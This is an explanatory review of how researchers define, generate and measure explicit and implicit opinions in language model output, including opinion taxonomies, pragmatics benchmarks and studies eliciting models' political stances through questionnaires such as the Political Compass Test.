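# Explicit and implicit opinions in language model output, and how they are placed in an opinion space

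## Opinions, stances and the three meanings of implicit

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on them, and people use these chatbots to answer questions, summarise news and write letters and essays. Much of the output is about matters on which people disagree, and it can favour one side. Sometimes the wording makes the preference plain, as in "I think the tax is unfair". In other cases a reader has to infer it from the facts a text selects and the points it stresses or omits. Linguists, computer scientists and political scientists study both kinds, and some of them turn their results into positions on a map of opinions, where they can compare a model with voters, parties or another model.

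These fields use the same few terms in different ways. "Implicit" alone has three meanings in the literature, and a result about one is easy to misread as a result about another.

### Opinions and facts

An opinion is a holder's subjective judgement about a target, whereas a factual statement is one that evidence could settle. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction in *Opinion dynamics*, a review of mathematical models of how opinions spread. They describe an opinion as dependent on the perception and judgement of a person or group, and factual content as independent of any individual. For example, if a city charges cars for entering its centre, "The charge is nine euros a day" is a factual statement even if the true figure is eight, while "The charge is too high" is an opinion even if everyone in the city agrees.

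Finding that line in real text is harder. In *Opinion Events* (2023), Lewandowska-Tomaszczyk, Liebeskind and colleagues collected posts and reviews from sites such as Reddit, Facebook and Rate My Professors and looked for wording that separates opinions from facts, and positive opinions from negative ones. They found tendencies, such as words that tend to appear in praise, but no marker that was necessary or sufficient. For example, "This essay is not stupid" can be followed by a mild correction ("it is rather not completed") or by harsher criticism ("it is appalling").

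They therefore define an opinion as an event rather than a type of sentence. In this event, a holder expresses a judgement about a target to an addressee, within a social and cultural context. The context can reverse the judgement. For example, "You are awful" is a compliment when said to someone who has just received the top mark in an exam. The definition also allows for opinions based on evidence, such as a judge's legal opinion.

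Liu (2017), in *Many Facets of Sentiment Analysis*, gives a more compact definition for use in software. An opinion has four parts, written (*g*, *s*, *h*, *t*): a target, a sentiment about the target, a holder, and the time at which the holder expresses it. In Liu's example, a camera reviewer loves the camera but adds that his wife finds it too heavy, so one text contains two holders with opposite sentiments. The holder is the difficult part to apply to text from a language model. When a chatbot writes "critics call the charge unfair", the critics hold the judgement, but that sentence alone does not show whether the answer as a whole favours their view. Time also matters, because companies often replace their models and a new version may answer differently.

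A stance is the direction of an opinion on an issue: for, against or neutral. It can differ from the tone of the wording. "I am delighted that the court struck down the charge" is a cheerful sentence with a stance against the charge. Linguists often use the word more broadly. *Opinion events and stance types* (Lewandowska-Tomaszczyk and Liebeskind, 2024) distinguishes affective, relational, epistemic and moral stances. The direction usually matters most when comparing positions on political issues.

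### Direct, indirect and implicit wording

*Navigating Opinion Space* (Liebeskind and Lewandowska-Tomaszczyk, 2024) sorts opinions by how openly the wording marks them, and uses the scheme to test whether ChatGPT and Gemini can write examples of each type.

An explicit direct opinion has a marker in its wording. Lewandowska-Tomaszczyk, in *Opinion Markers*, lists the usual ones: verbs such as "believe" and "doubt", adjectives and adverbs such as "good" and "sadly", nouns such as "view", phrases such as "in my opinion", and comparatives and superlatives. An explicit indirect opinion uses some other visible device, such as a rhetorical question, reported speech or an emotional appeal. An implicit opinion has no marker, so the reader must infer it from context.

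Opinions of every type can be positive, negative, ambiguous or balanced. A balanced opinion contains both praise and criticism. An ambiguous one can be read as positive or negative, as in this example from *Opinion Events*: "My mother never made chocolate cake, which we all hated." The family may have hated the cake or the lack of it. The table applies the whole scheme to the city's charge on cars, using invented sentences and facts.

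| | Positive | Negative | Ambiguous | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit direct | "I think the charge is fair." | "The charge is a disaster." | "I believe the charge will have extraordinary effects." | "In my view the charge is good for the air and too hard on low earners." |
| Explicit indirect | "Who could object to cleaner air?" | "If you back the charge, you have no heart for nurses on night shifts." | "My neighbour says the charge will change everything." | "Doctors praise the charge, and shopkeepers dread it." |
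| Implicit | "Traffic fell by a fifth after the charge began." | "A night nurse now pays the charge five times a week." | "The charge began on Monday, and by noon the streets were empty." | "Traffic fell by a fifth, and four shops on the high street closed." |

The boundaries between the rows have changed over time. *Opinion Events* lists rhetorical questions among the implicit devices, with irony and metaphor, whereas *Navigating Opinion Space* puts them under explicit indirect. The earlier paper is also slightly inconsistent, since it counts comparatives as explicit markers but gives "This hall is more crowded than the other" as an example of an implicit text.

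The treatment of reported speech makes the biggest practical difference. Under the taxonomy, "he said the charge is unfair" is an explicit indirect opinion. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how prompts change the register of a model's answers, instead instructs its labelling model to class reports of other people's views with objective facts, and to label a sentence as opinion only when the author's own viewpoint is clearly in the foreground. If a chatbot's answer consists entirely of "supporters say" and "opponents say" sentences, all of them convey opinions under the taxonomy but none do under the paper's rule. The share of opinionated sentences in a model's output is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

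### When an opinion and a fact share their wording

Someone who says "It is raining" over the phone may be standing in the rain and reporting it, or may be indoors, see water falling from the roof, and conclude that it is raining. Liebeskind and Lewandowska-Tomaszczyk treat the second case as an implicit opinion, short for "I think it is raining". They point out that people can't tell the two cases apart without knowing where the speaker is, because the words are identical. A classifier that receives only the sentence has the same problem.

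The example illustrates the point about wording well, but rain is an odd subject for an opinion because the speaker could check by going outside. The indoor speaker omits a hedge, while political texts more often omit an evaluation. Liu's notion of a fact-implied opinion fits that case better. For example, a customer who reports that a valley has formed in the middle of a week-old mattress is stating a fact that anyone could check, but the sentence clearly implies a negative opinion of the mattress.

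Liu separates personal reports of this kind from news such as a fall in the unemployment rate. A person who posts the news may well approve of it, but the sentence itself contains nobody's experience or evaluation. Liu recommends that software use common sense to label such a sentence by whether the fact is desirable for the thing it concerns. This works for mattresses, but less well where people disagree about what is desirable. Rising Google profits, Liu's own example, please shareholders but not competitors. A drop in traffic can be good news to a resident and bad news to a shopkeeper, so the stance a reader infers depends partly on who the reader is.

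In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher H. P. Grice (1975) uses the term "implicature" for what a speaker means by saying something else. In the example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party and she replies "I have to work". She has not said that she will stay away, but Alan can infer it by assuming that her reply is relevant to his question. Speakers can also imply things by omission. A referee for a philosophy job can imply that a candidate is weak at philosophy by praising only the candidate's English and regular attendance.

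Two features of implicature also apply to political text. First, a speaker can cancel a conversational implicature. If Barb had added that she might be able to leave early, she would no longer have implied a refusal. Similarly, "traffic fell by a fifth, though that hardly justifies the charge" no longer implies support for the charge. Second, no known rule computes implicatures reliably. "Some athletes smoke" suggests that not all of them do, but the same reasoning wrongly predicts that it also suggests that not even several do.

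Grice's account also concerns what a speaker means, and philosophers can dispute whether a language model means anything. Research on the stance of generated text does not need to settle this dispute, because it can record what readers infer from the text.

### Three uses of "implicit"

In the taxonomy above, "implicit" describes wording. An implicit opinion is a sentence or passage without opinion markers, and readers can look for one in any text, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

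Other researchers call an opinion implicit because of how they obtained it. They ask the model to write an essay or a summary, then work out which side the text favours. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025), for example, a language model writes about a political topic, and a second model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, labels the text on a five-point scale from exclusively positive to exclusively negative, with a separate label for refusals. A position inferred this way is an implied stance, while a stated stance is the position a model gives when asked for its view.

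The remaining meaning of "implicit" comes from psychology. An implicit association is a link between a group and a trait that shows in a model's choices without ever being stated. For example, if a model keeps pairing "selfish" with drivers and "responsible" with cyclists in a word-matching test, the pattern of pairings is the evidence for the association. The output may contain no passage to interpret and no position on any policy.

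One text can be explicit in one of these senses and implicit in another. Suppose a user asks for a blog post about the charge on cars without naming a side, and the model's post begins "The charge is a disaster for small shops". The wording is explicit, but the post gives only an implied stance, since nobody asked the model for its view and a researcher has to infer one. Now suppose a user asks "Do you support the charge?" and the model replies "Traffic fell by a fifth in the first year". The user has asked for a stated stance and received an implicit opinion, much as Alan did from Barb. A model might also write balanced posts about the charge and still pair drivers with selfishness in a matching test.

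A finding that a model is "neutral explicitly and biased implicitly" could describe at least three different results, which would need different remedies. The model might avoid phrases like "I believe" but select its facts from one side. It might decline to answer when asked, then write one-sided essays. Or its answers and essays might both be even-handed, with a skew showing only in the matching test.

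### Opinion space

To compare stances on several issues at once, a researcher can place them in an opinion space, which Starnini and colleagues define as the set of all values that an opinion can take. In a yes-or-no referendum, the set has two members. Surveys often offer five steps from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which researchers code as −2 to +2, and the European Social Survey uses a scale from 0 to 10. With several issues, each issue is a dimension and a respondent's answers form a point.

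Take two statements: "The city should charge cars" and "The city should cap rents". Ana answers +2 and +1, Ben answers +1 and +1, and Chloe answers +2 and −2. On a sheet of graph paper they are three points, and the ordinary straight-line distance between two points measures how far the two people disagree:

- Ana and Ben: √(1² + 0²) = 1
- Ana and Chloe: √(0² + 3²) = 3
- Ben and Chloe: √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2

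Ana is much closer to Ben than to Chloe, although she and Chloe agree completely about cars. That agreement is visible in their coordinates but not in the distance alone. *SimPol* (2026), which simulates political polarisation in European countries, describes this Euclidean distance as a direct measure of disagreement that doesn't require sorting people into camps first.

The way distance is measured is still a choice. *Vector Opinion Dynamics in a Bounded Confidence Consensus Model* simulates people who influence each other only if their opinions are close enough, meaning within either a circle or a square around each person's point. If the limit in the example is 3, Ben and Chloe are too far apart for the circle, at 3.2, but compatible under the square, because they differ by no more than 3 on either issue. Both versions give cars and rents equal weight, which Ben and Chloe might not.

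Distance means disagreement only if the coordinates are positions on issues. Computer scientists also place words in spaces called embeddings, in which words lie close together when they occur in similar surroundings. Lewandowska-Tomaszczyk and colleagues computed one from 25 datasets of offensive language and found a similarity of 0.86 between "good" and "bad", against 0.35 between "good" and "excellent". Opposites keep the same company. A map that arranged texts by vocabulary could put a speech for the charge right beside a speech against it. (The "opinion space" in the title of *Navigating Opinion Space* is looser again, a figure of speech for the range of opinion types, without coordinates.)

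### What "the model's opinion" refers to

Ana fills in a survey once and gets one point. A language model is harder to place because it produces text partly at random. Given the words so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. The software draws one piece at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. After "The charge is", a model might assign "fair" a probability of 40 per cent and "unfair" 35 per cent, and the rest of the answer then depends on which word is drawn. Liebeskind and Lewandowska-Tomaszczyk note that the same prompt can therefore produce different examples each time in their own experiment.

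Training determines the probabilities in two broad stages. In the first, the model learns to predict a very large body of text by many authors, and it can continue a pamphlet from either side of a debate in that side's style. In the second, called post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, which makes some kinds of reply much more likely than others. A model that would have continued an argument in its author's voice may instead reply as a polite assistant that lists considerations on both sides or declines to choose. Post-training can therefore change which stance a model states, how often it states one, and how openly.

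"The model's opinion" is best read as a distribution over outputs for a given prompt. If 100 runs of one question produce 60 answers for the charge, 30 neutral ones and 10 against, those proportions are the result, and any single answer is one draw from the distribution. In opinion space, the model's answers form a cloud of points. Their average can mislead, because a model that answers +2 half the time and −2 the other half has the same mean, zero, as a model that is always neutral. Refusals have no coordinates, so a researcher who codes them as zero wrongly counts them as neutral answers.

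## Asking models to write explicit and implicit opinions

Implicit opinions are hard to collect because they lack markers such as "I think", which software can search for across millions of posts. In 2024, Liebeskind and Lewandowska-Tomaszczyk instead asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and Google's Gemini to write examples of each type in their taxonomy. It was an early test of whether chatbots can produce an implicit opinion on request.

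### The prompt and the conversation

The prompt had up to six parts:

1. A role: the model should act as a linguistic expert.
2. The taxonomy's definition of one type of opinion.
3. A separate set of examples, which the researchers added only for implicit opinions because the other definitions already contained some.
4. The task: 50 diverse examples that fit the definition and illustrate different linguistic phenomena.
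5. An emotional appeal: "My job depends on how good and diverse these examples are."
6. An instruction not to be chatty and to return only the requested output.

Earlier research had reported that emotional appeals like this one improve a model's answers. The researchers had first split explicit opinions into two smaller requests, one for verbs such as "think" and one for evaluative adjectives and adverbs, but both chatbots mixed the two kinds each time. A single long, detailed definition with many examples worked better.

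Liebeskind and Lewandowska-Tomaszczyk describe their method as chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. But none of the six parts includes an instruction to write such steps, and the last one discourages them.

Each chatbot received all the requests in one conversation. It wrote explicit direct opinions first, then explicit indirect ones, then implicit ones, and finally tried to turn its last batch into factual statements. When a chatbot started on the implicit opinions, the conversation already contained 100 explicit ones it had written, and it may have continued the pattern. Starting a new conversation for each type would have ruled this out.

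### What the chatbots wrote

Both chatbots supplied 50 explicit direct opinions, and the researchers count all of them as accurate. Gemini also sorted its sentences into groups without being asked, and put "The new tax policy is a disaster" under lexical framing. The count is generous, because ten of Gemini's sentences express personal feelings or experiences, such as "I love my country", which the researchers themselves consider marginal opinions at most. *Opinion Identification using a Conversational Large Language Model* (Liebeskind and Lewandowska-Tomaszczyk, 2024), a short companion paper for the FLAIRS conference, reports the same totals and gives "We've seen this accident" as another example of these personal sentences. It describes the same experiment, so it isn't a replication.

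ChatGPT and Gemini also supplied 50 explicit indirect opinions each. All of ChatGPT's used a rhetorical question, such as "Can't you see the blatant injustice in our legal system?" Gemini used more varied devices, including reported speech, backhanded compliments and appeals to fear, and labelled the device in each opinion. Some of these labels are doubtful. For example, it labelled "This movie is so bad, it's almost funny" as sarcasm, although "bad" is a very direct opinion marker.

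Implicit opinions were the hardest for the models to write. ChatGPT stopped at 25 examples, all of which had explicit markers, as in "I think that the movie was fantastic". Gemini stopped at 30, and the researchers accepted 28 of them.

That figure depends on a loose reading of the paper's own taxonomy, which lists evaluative adjectives and phrases such as "I love" as explicit markers and reported speech as explicit indirect. The paper prints six of the sentences it accepts as implicit, and four of them have explicit markers. One begins "Her research is groundbreaking", another calls a film "meh" and not worth the hype, a third says of some artwork "I love it", and a fourth recommends a restaurant because "everyone says it's amazing". Only the other two, about a politician who "just talks the talk" and a man who has "a way with words", are plausibly implicit. Gemini avoided "I think" and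 ChatGPT did not, but none of the published examples from either chatbot implies a judgement by stating a plain fact, as the report of a valley in a week-old mattress does.

A second rater might have caught this, but the paper does not report inter-rater agreement. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) describes the same difficulty in a study where people and models labelled evaluative sentences. Agreement was too low to train a reliable classifier on the labels, and the researchers could not tell whether annotators had reacted to explicit or implicit evaluation. They recommend specifying in the guidelines which kind counts and having annotators mark the exact words behind each label. An annotator asked to mark the evaluative words in "Her research is groundbreaking" would probably have marked "groundbreaking".

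The samples are also small. Each chatbot wrote about 130 sentences in a single session, and a second session might have produced different results. The researchers did not tune the prompt for either chatbot, though tuning might have helped ChatGPT.

The examples don't show which opinions either chatbot favours. The prompt asked for variety, so Gemini's explicit opinions include a call for the United States to leave the Paris climate agreement, a recommendation to invest in renewable energy, and "I am convinced that the Earth is flat". ChatGPT's failure to write implicit opinions on request also doesn't show that its ordinary writing is free of them. A model that fails when a prompt asks for "an implicit opinion" might still select facts from one side when it summarises the news.

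### Turning opinions into facts

In the last step of the conversation, the researchers asked each chatbot to rewrite its supposedly implicit opinions as factual statements. The table shows some of the results, with a few sentences shortened.

| Chatbot | Opinion | Rewritten "fact" | Researchers' verdict on the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | "I think that the movie was fantastic" | "The movie received positive reviews" | Fact |
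| ChatGPT | "I suppose the concert ended late" | "The concert ended at midnight" | Fact |
| ChatGPT | "My opinion is that the law should be revised" | "The law is under review" | Fact |
| Gemini | "The movie was just meh" | "The movie received mixed reviews" | Explicit indirect opinion |
| Gemini | "What a stunning view" | "The panorama from the mountaintop offers breathtaking visuals" | Explicit indirect opinion |
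| Gemini | "Her research is groundbreaking" | "Her research has significant potential" | Implicit opinion |

The researchers counted none of Gemini's 30 rewrites as facts. By their classification, 25 implicit opinions became explicit indirect ones, three stayed implicit, and two explicit indirect opinions stayed explicit indirect. They conclude that the models can convert opinions with explicit markers but not indirect or implicit ones. However, ChatGPT had only explicit sentences to convert and Gemini had nearly all the others, so differences between the chatbots could equally explain the result. The researchers also judged similar sentences inconsistently, counting ChatGPT's "The movie received positive reviews" as a fact but not Gemini's "The movie received mixed reviews."

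A more serious problem is that ChatGPT's successful rewrites invent information. They are phrased as factual statements, but the original sentences give no reason to believe them. For example, supposing that a concert ended late doesn't mean that it ended at midnight. Loving a film doesn't mean that critics liked it, and wanting a law revised doesn't mean that anyone is reviewing it.

Many opinions may have no faithful conversion. No fact is equivalent to "the law should be revised", and the nearest one is that the speaker wants it revised. Wikipedia's neutrality policy takes this approach, with a rule that editors should attribute opinions to the people who hold them. *Seeing Like an AI* (2024), which tests how models apply the policy, includes this rule in its prompt for rewriting biased edits. But under the taxonomy an attributed opinion is reported speech, and therefore still an explicit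 indirect opinion, so a model that followed Wikipedia's rule would have failed the conversion test.

### Supplying the missing context

An implicit opinion can have the same wording as a fact, so Liebeskind and Lewandowska-Tomaszczyk then asked both chatbots to write a few sentences of context that would make each of seven sentences opinionated. The seven included "It is raining" and several of Gemini's earlier examples.

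ChatGPT put "in her opinion" or "in his opinion" into all seven passages, although implicit opinions lack such markers. Gemini's passage about the rain is subtler. Its narrator says, "I peeked out the window and groaned. It is raining. Perfect." and then complains about not being able to wear new sandals. A reader can infer the annoyance from the groan and the sarcasm. But this opinion differs from the one in the researchers' example, because their speaker was indoors and guessing that it was raining, while Gemini's narrator has seen the rain and dislikes it.

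The companion paper concludes that models need prompts with richer context "at the training phase". The experiment did not train either model, so it supports only the simpler claim that context in the prompt can help.

In *Opinion events and stance types*, published at the end of 2024, Lewandowska-Tomaszczyk and Liebeskind asked the same two chatbots for expressions of affective, relational, epistemic and moral stance, together with their contexts. In the example of the city's charge on cars, "I dread the charge" is affective because it expresses a feeling, and "I'm with the shopkeepers on this" is relational because it places the speaker alongside other people. "It will probably fail" is epistemic because it conveys a degree of certainty, and "It is wrong to charge night nurses" is moral. They report that analysing these types led to more success in generating contexts. The gain may come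 from the more specific requests rather than from any change in the models.

### How well newer models read implied meaning

Several tests from 2026 ask models to interpret implied meaning, and compare their answers with people's.

In *PILAPS*, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026) tested eight models on 1,886 multiple-choice items in English and Mandarin. The items cover irony, indirect requests, and indirect replies such as Barb's "I have to work". Some use scenes written for the test, and others use existing dialogue, including dialogue from television comedies.

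Arai and Ren (2026), in *DRInQ*, kept the wording of a question fixed and changed the scene. When a stern father asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is gaming, he is ordering her to stop playing. When a panicked student asks classmates the same question, it implies that the student hasn't done the homework. "It is raining" posed the same problem, but here the model gets the missing context.

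Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, used 271 utterances that each imply some statement *b*. A model succeeded on an utterance *u* if it gave the implied statement a higher probability than its opposite:

P(*b* | *u*) > P(not *b* | *u*)

The researchers then added a sentence that cancels the implication and checked whether the probability of *b* fell. The table compares people with the best model on each kind of material.

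| Material | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Humour in an English-language sitcom (Cao and colleagues) | 66% | 78% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Irony in the same sitcom (Cao and colleagues) | 85% | 95% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Questions in changing scenes, hard items (Arai and Ren) | 88% | 67% (OpenAI o3) |
| Invented two-line exchanges (Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues) | 91% | 81% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
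| Real telephone conversations (Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues) | 78% | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher than native speakers in five of six comparisons on the sitcom dialogue, which covered three phenomena in each language. It averaged 97 per cent on the purpose-written English scenes. The human scores come from only ten people per language, and memorised scripts may have helped the model. The researchers changed only the characters' names in the dialogue, and the correct answer to each humour item was the show's original punchline. However, most of the other models did worse than people, though they could have memorised the same scripts.

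When models misread the sitcom items, they took the words literally more often than people did when they made errors. On Chinese irony, literal readings made up 76 per cent of the models' errors and 15 per cent of people's. Arai and Ren found the opposite error, in which a model reads too much into a remark. In one scene, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one, who is struggling with heavy bags, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself". Such errors matter for opinions because a model may find hostility or criticism where readers find none.

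The gap between o3 and people comes partly from how Arai and Ren built the test. They chose the 400 hard items partly because models and annotators tended to disagree on them, and they counted an answer as correct if at least four of five people had chosen it. On the full set, GPT-4o scored about 82 per cent.

The telephone result is more worrying, because a model that guessed would score 50 per cent. Success on the easier material can mislead too. When Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the utterance and its context from the prompt and asked only about the implied statement, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got every item right on sentences where "some" implies "not all". With the full prompt, they could therefore have answered from what is usually true, without inferring anything from the speaker's words.

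Models did better at cancellation itself. On the telephone conversations, the best model lowered the probability of the implied statement in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 92 per cent for people. But it recognised the implication and then lowered its probability in only 40 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for people. Such a model could miss that a reported fall in traffic implies support for the charge, even if it takes account of a later remark that the fall hardly justifies the charge.

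These tests mostly concern everyday intentions, such as whether someone wants a window closed. *EMBRACE* (2025) deals more directly with implied opinions, comparing how people and models respond to harmful opinions in conversation. It finds that models reply more neutrally when the opinion is implicit, whereas people openly disagree with it. The neutral replies could mean that the models failed to detect the opinion, or that they detected it but were uncertain how to answer.

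### How well newer models write it

Newer models can write good hints when the aim is for everyone to understand them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Same Wavelength?*, tested this with a guessing game. A speaker sees a scale, such as hot to cold, and a target number from 0 to 100, then gives a short clue from which a listener guesses the number. For 70, one person wrote "early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76. The largest models guessed about as accurately as people. As speakers, they gave better clues when the researchers added a calculation that simulates the listener. It chooses a clue *u* for a target *s* with this probability:

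P(*u* | *s*) = P(*s* | *u*) / Σ P(*s* | *u*′)

Here P(*s* | *u*) is the chance that a listener who takes the clue literally would guess the target, and the sum is over all candidate clues *u*′. A clue therefore scores well if such a listener is more likely to guess the target from it than from the alternatives.

Models have more difficulty when a hint should be subtle. In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) had models play a four-player game in which a storyteller gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some, but not all, of the other players identify it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's clues were too obvious to score 59 per cent of the time, and GPT-5's 75 per cent of the time, because all the other players identified the picture. For a picture of a many-headed dragon, GPT-5 gave the clue "Too many heads of department". The stronger models gave 30 to 50 per cent fewer obvious clues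 when they knew that they shared a set of stories with one other player. In a related task, models had to write a story with a hidden political meaning that one reader would catch and another would miss, and every model usually failed.

The guessers in these games were also models. The researchers did not test human players, who might find the balance difficult too, and they note that newer models have come out since their experiments. Even so, the results resemble ChatGPT's "in her opinion" from 2024, in that the models tend to state what they should leave for others to infer.

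Arai and Ren saw a similar tendency when they compared scenes written by GPT-4o and by people. One task was to write a scene in which "Are we having dinner at home tonight?" is an insult. A human writer had a husband ask it after his wife's cooking had failed. GPT-4o had an adult child ask it "mockingly" on seeing a parent's messy dining area, and the adverb makes the insult explicit. Raters found GPT-4o's scenes novel more often, but they understood the intended meaning more reliably from the human scenes. Leaving the insult implicit still has a risk, since a reader could also take the husband's question as an attempt to console his wife.

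Writers have made the same complaint about fiction. *Fabula* (2026), a paper about a storytelling tool developed with writers, lists a lack of nuance and subtext among the criticisms of earlier models, but describes newer models as better at creative writing. In one experiment, researchers further trained models on the works of particular authors, and the models produced short prose in those authors' styles. Judges with graduate-level training in writing rated the prose a success without knowing who or what had written it.

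## Asking a model for its own opinion

The most direct way to find out where a model stands on the city's charge on cars is to ask it. The reply is a stated stance, and much of the early research on the politics of language models used questionnaires to collect such replies. But an assistant often says that it has no opinions, or lists the arguments on both sides without choosing a side. Researchers handle these replies differently, and their choice of method can change the stance they report.

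### Four ways to ask

| Route | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | A question with lettered options | The probability of each letter as the start of the reply | The model might rarely start a reply with a letter |
| Forced choice | The same question, plus an instruction to pick one option | One option | The instruction rules out "it depends", and its wording can change the choice |
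| Unforced multiple choice | The same question without the instruction | An option, or a reply that picks none | Many replies fit no option |
| Open question | "What do you think of the charge?" | Free text | Someone has to label the text, and small changes in wording still matter |

Reading probabilities looks like the most precise route, because a single run gives a number for every option instead of one random draw. But the numbers can mislead. Suppose a prompt asks whether the city should charge cars, with A for yes and B for no. The model gives "A" a probability of 0.30 and "B" 0.20. It gives 0.45 to "As", the first word of "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", and 0.05 to everything else. A researcher who compares only the letters calculates:

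P(A | A or B) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6

The result looks like 60 per cent support for the charge, although the model would decline to answer in nearly half of all runs. Forcing a choice also hides the refusals, because the instruction makes the model less likely to begin with "As", which would start a refusal.

### The Political Compass Test

The Political Compass Test is an online questionnaire that researchers have often given to language models. It has 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". They cover personal social values (18 propositions), the economy (14), wider society (12), the respondent's country and the world (7), sex (6) and religion (5). The respondent can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on two axes, one from economic left to right and the other from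 libertarian to authoritarian.

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined how much a model's result depends on how researchers ask. They found 12 earlier articles that had given the Political Compass Test to a language model. Ten of these used prompts meant to make the model pick one of the test's four answers. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5. Only three checked the robustness of their results beyond repeating the same prompts.

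In January 2024 the team ran its own experiments on ten models. It first presented each proposition with the four options and no instruction to choose, and counted an answer as valid if the model picked exactly one option. It then added one of four prompts meant to force a choice. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest included a warning that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die.

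| Model | Valid answers without forcing | Valid answers with forcing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (two versions) | None | Few or none |
| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | None for one, 1 of 62 for the other | At least 81% |
| Zephyr 7B | None | Most with the mildest prompt |
| Llama 2 (three sizes) | 6.5% to 45% | Complied with plain instructions, but not with threats of bad consequences |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 71% | Most with the mildest prompt |
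| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 76% | 100% |

Most of these models could not have completed the test without forcing. Even the most compliant one gave invalid answers to about a quarter of the propositions.

The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers, spread evenly across the ten models. Of these, 95 per cent stressed that the model could not express an opinion, 63 per cent argued for both sides, 22 per cent argued for one side, and only 6 per cent were outright refusals. The one-sided replies are the most awkward for the test because they imply a stance, yet a researcher who keeps only valid answers discards them. For example, a reply might disclaim any opinion about a tax and then give only arguments against it.

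The next experiment changed a few words of the question but kept everything else the same, including a forcing prompt. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "What is your view on the following proposition", and tried them on the two models that gave the most valid answers. Mistral 7B v0.1 moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5), where the first number is the economic position (negative is left) and the second is the social position (negative is libertarian). GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). These shifts are about 2.9 and 3.0 in straight-line distance, both larger than the gap between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart.

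Rewording the prompt completely reversed some answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when prompted for its "thoughts", but disagreed when prompted for its "view". Its answers reversed in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's did on 14. Answers to the other propositions were more stable.

Finally, the team asked the same two models to give their opinion on each proposition in free text, such as a blog post or an opinion piece, instead of multiple choice. GPT-4 labelled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels on at least 99 of 100 texts from each model. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in multiple choice and mostly disagreed in free text. No proposition changed in the other direction. Small changes to the prompt still reversed GPT-3.5's position on 13 propositions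 and Mistral's on 10.

Röttger and colleagues report that the free-text answers were generally more right-leaning and more libertarian. That shift is hard to interpret because every reversal went from agreement to disagreement. A model that disagrees with most propositions when it writes an opinion piece will seem to move right on the left-wing ones, whatever its own leaning. The free-text prompts also included an instruction to take "a clear stance by either agreeing or disagreeing". The experiment therefore compares two kinds of forced answer and doesn't show what the models would have written if they could have stayed neutral.

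The paper recommends using tests that resemble what users do, checking results with several wordings, and limiting claims to the setting of the test. For example, a study could report that GPT-3.5 agreed with a proposition in ten specific prompts, but that result would not be enough to call GPT-3.5 left-wing.

### Eight ways to get a survey answer

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods of getting a multiple-choice answer from a model. The models had to predict how real people had answered, rather than give their own opinions. Each prompt described a respondent, told the model that it was a political scientist predicting responses, and asked a question such as how that person had voted. The study generated 32 million answers, using ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and four surveys from the United States and Germany.

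They also asked each question in four formats, with the options written out or lettered, and in the original or reverse order. The table shows how well the largest models' answers agreed across formats, measured by Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Method | How it works | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Read the probability of each option as the start of the reply | 0.27 |
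| First-token restricted | Do the same, but block everything except the options | 0.53 |
| Answer prefix | Read the probabilities after a fixed opening, "My answer is" | 0.32 |
| Restricted choice | Let the model write only one of the valid options | 0.74 |
| Restricted reasoning | Let the model write its reasoning, then one valid option | 0.69 |
| Verbalised distribution | Have the model write a probability for every option | 0.60 |
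| Open-ended classification | Let the model reply freely, then have it pick the option that fits the reply | 0.76 |
| Open-ended distribution | Let the model reply freely, then have it write a probability for every option | 0.69 |

The methods that read probabilities directly were the least consistent, which suggests that the probabilities depended on an option's letter or position as well as its content. These methods also often predicted people's answers poorly, and Ahnert and colleagues advise against them. Restricted choice best predicted individual votes, while verbalised distributions consistently matched the spread of answers within groups well. Having the model write out its reasoning first did not reliably help.

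The consistency results are the most relevant to a model's own stance. If reversing the options changes a predicted vote, it could also change a stated opinion, and a researcher can check for this without knowing the right answer. The accuracy results apply much less well, because Ahnert and colleagues could compare each prediction with a real person's answer, and there is no equivalent for the model's own opinion. They leave open whether their findings apply to tests of the models themselves.

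Their preferred methods can also lose a model's refusal to take a side, though this matters little in simulation. If Ana ticked "agree" in a survey, software that limits the model to the listed options removes nothing she said. But when the question is about the model's own view, the same software rules out "I'd rather not take a side", which may be the model's usual answer. Open-ended classification can keep that answer, but only if the researcher adds a category for it.

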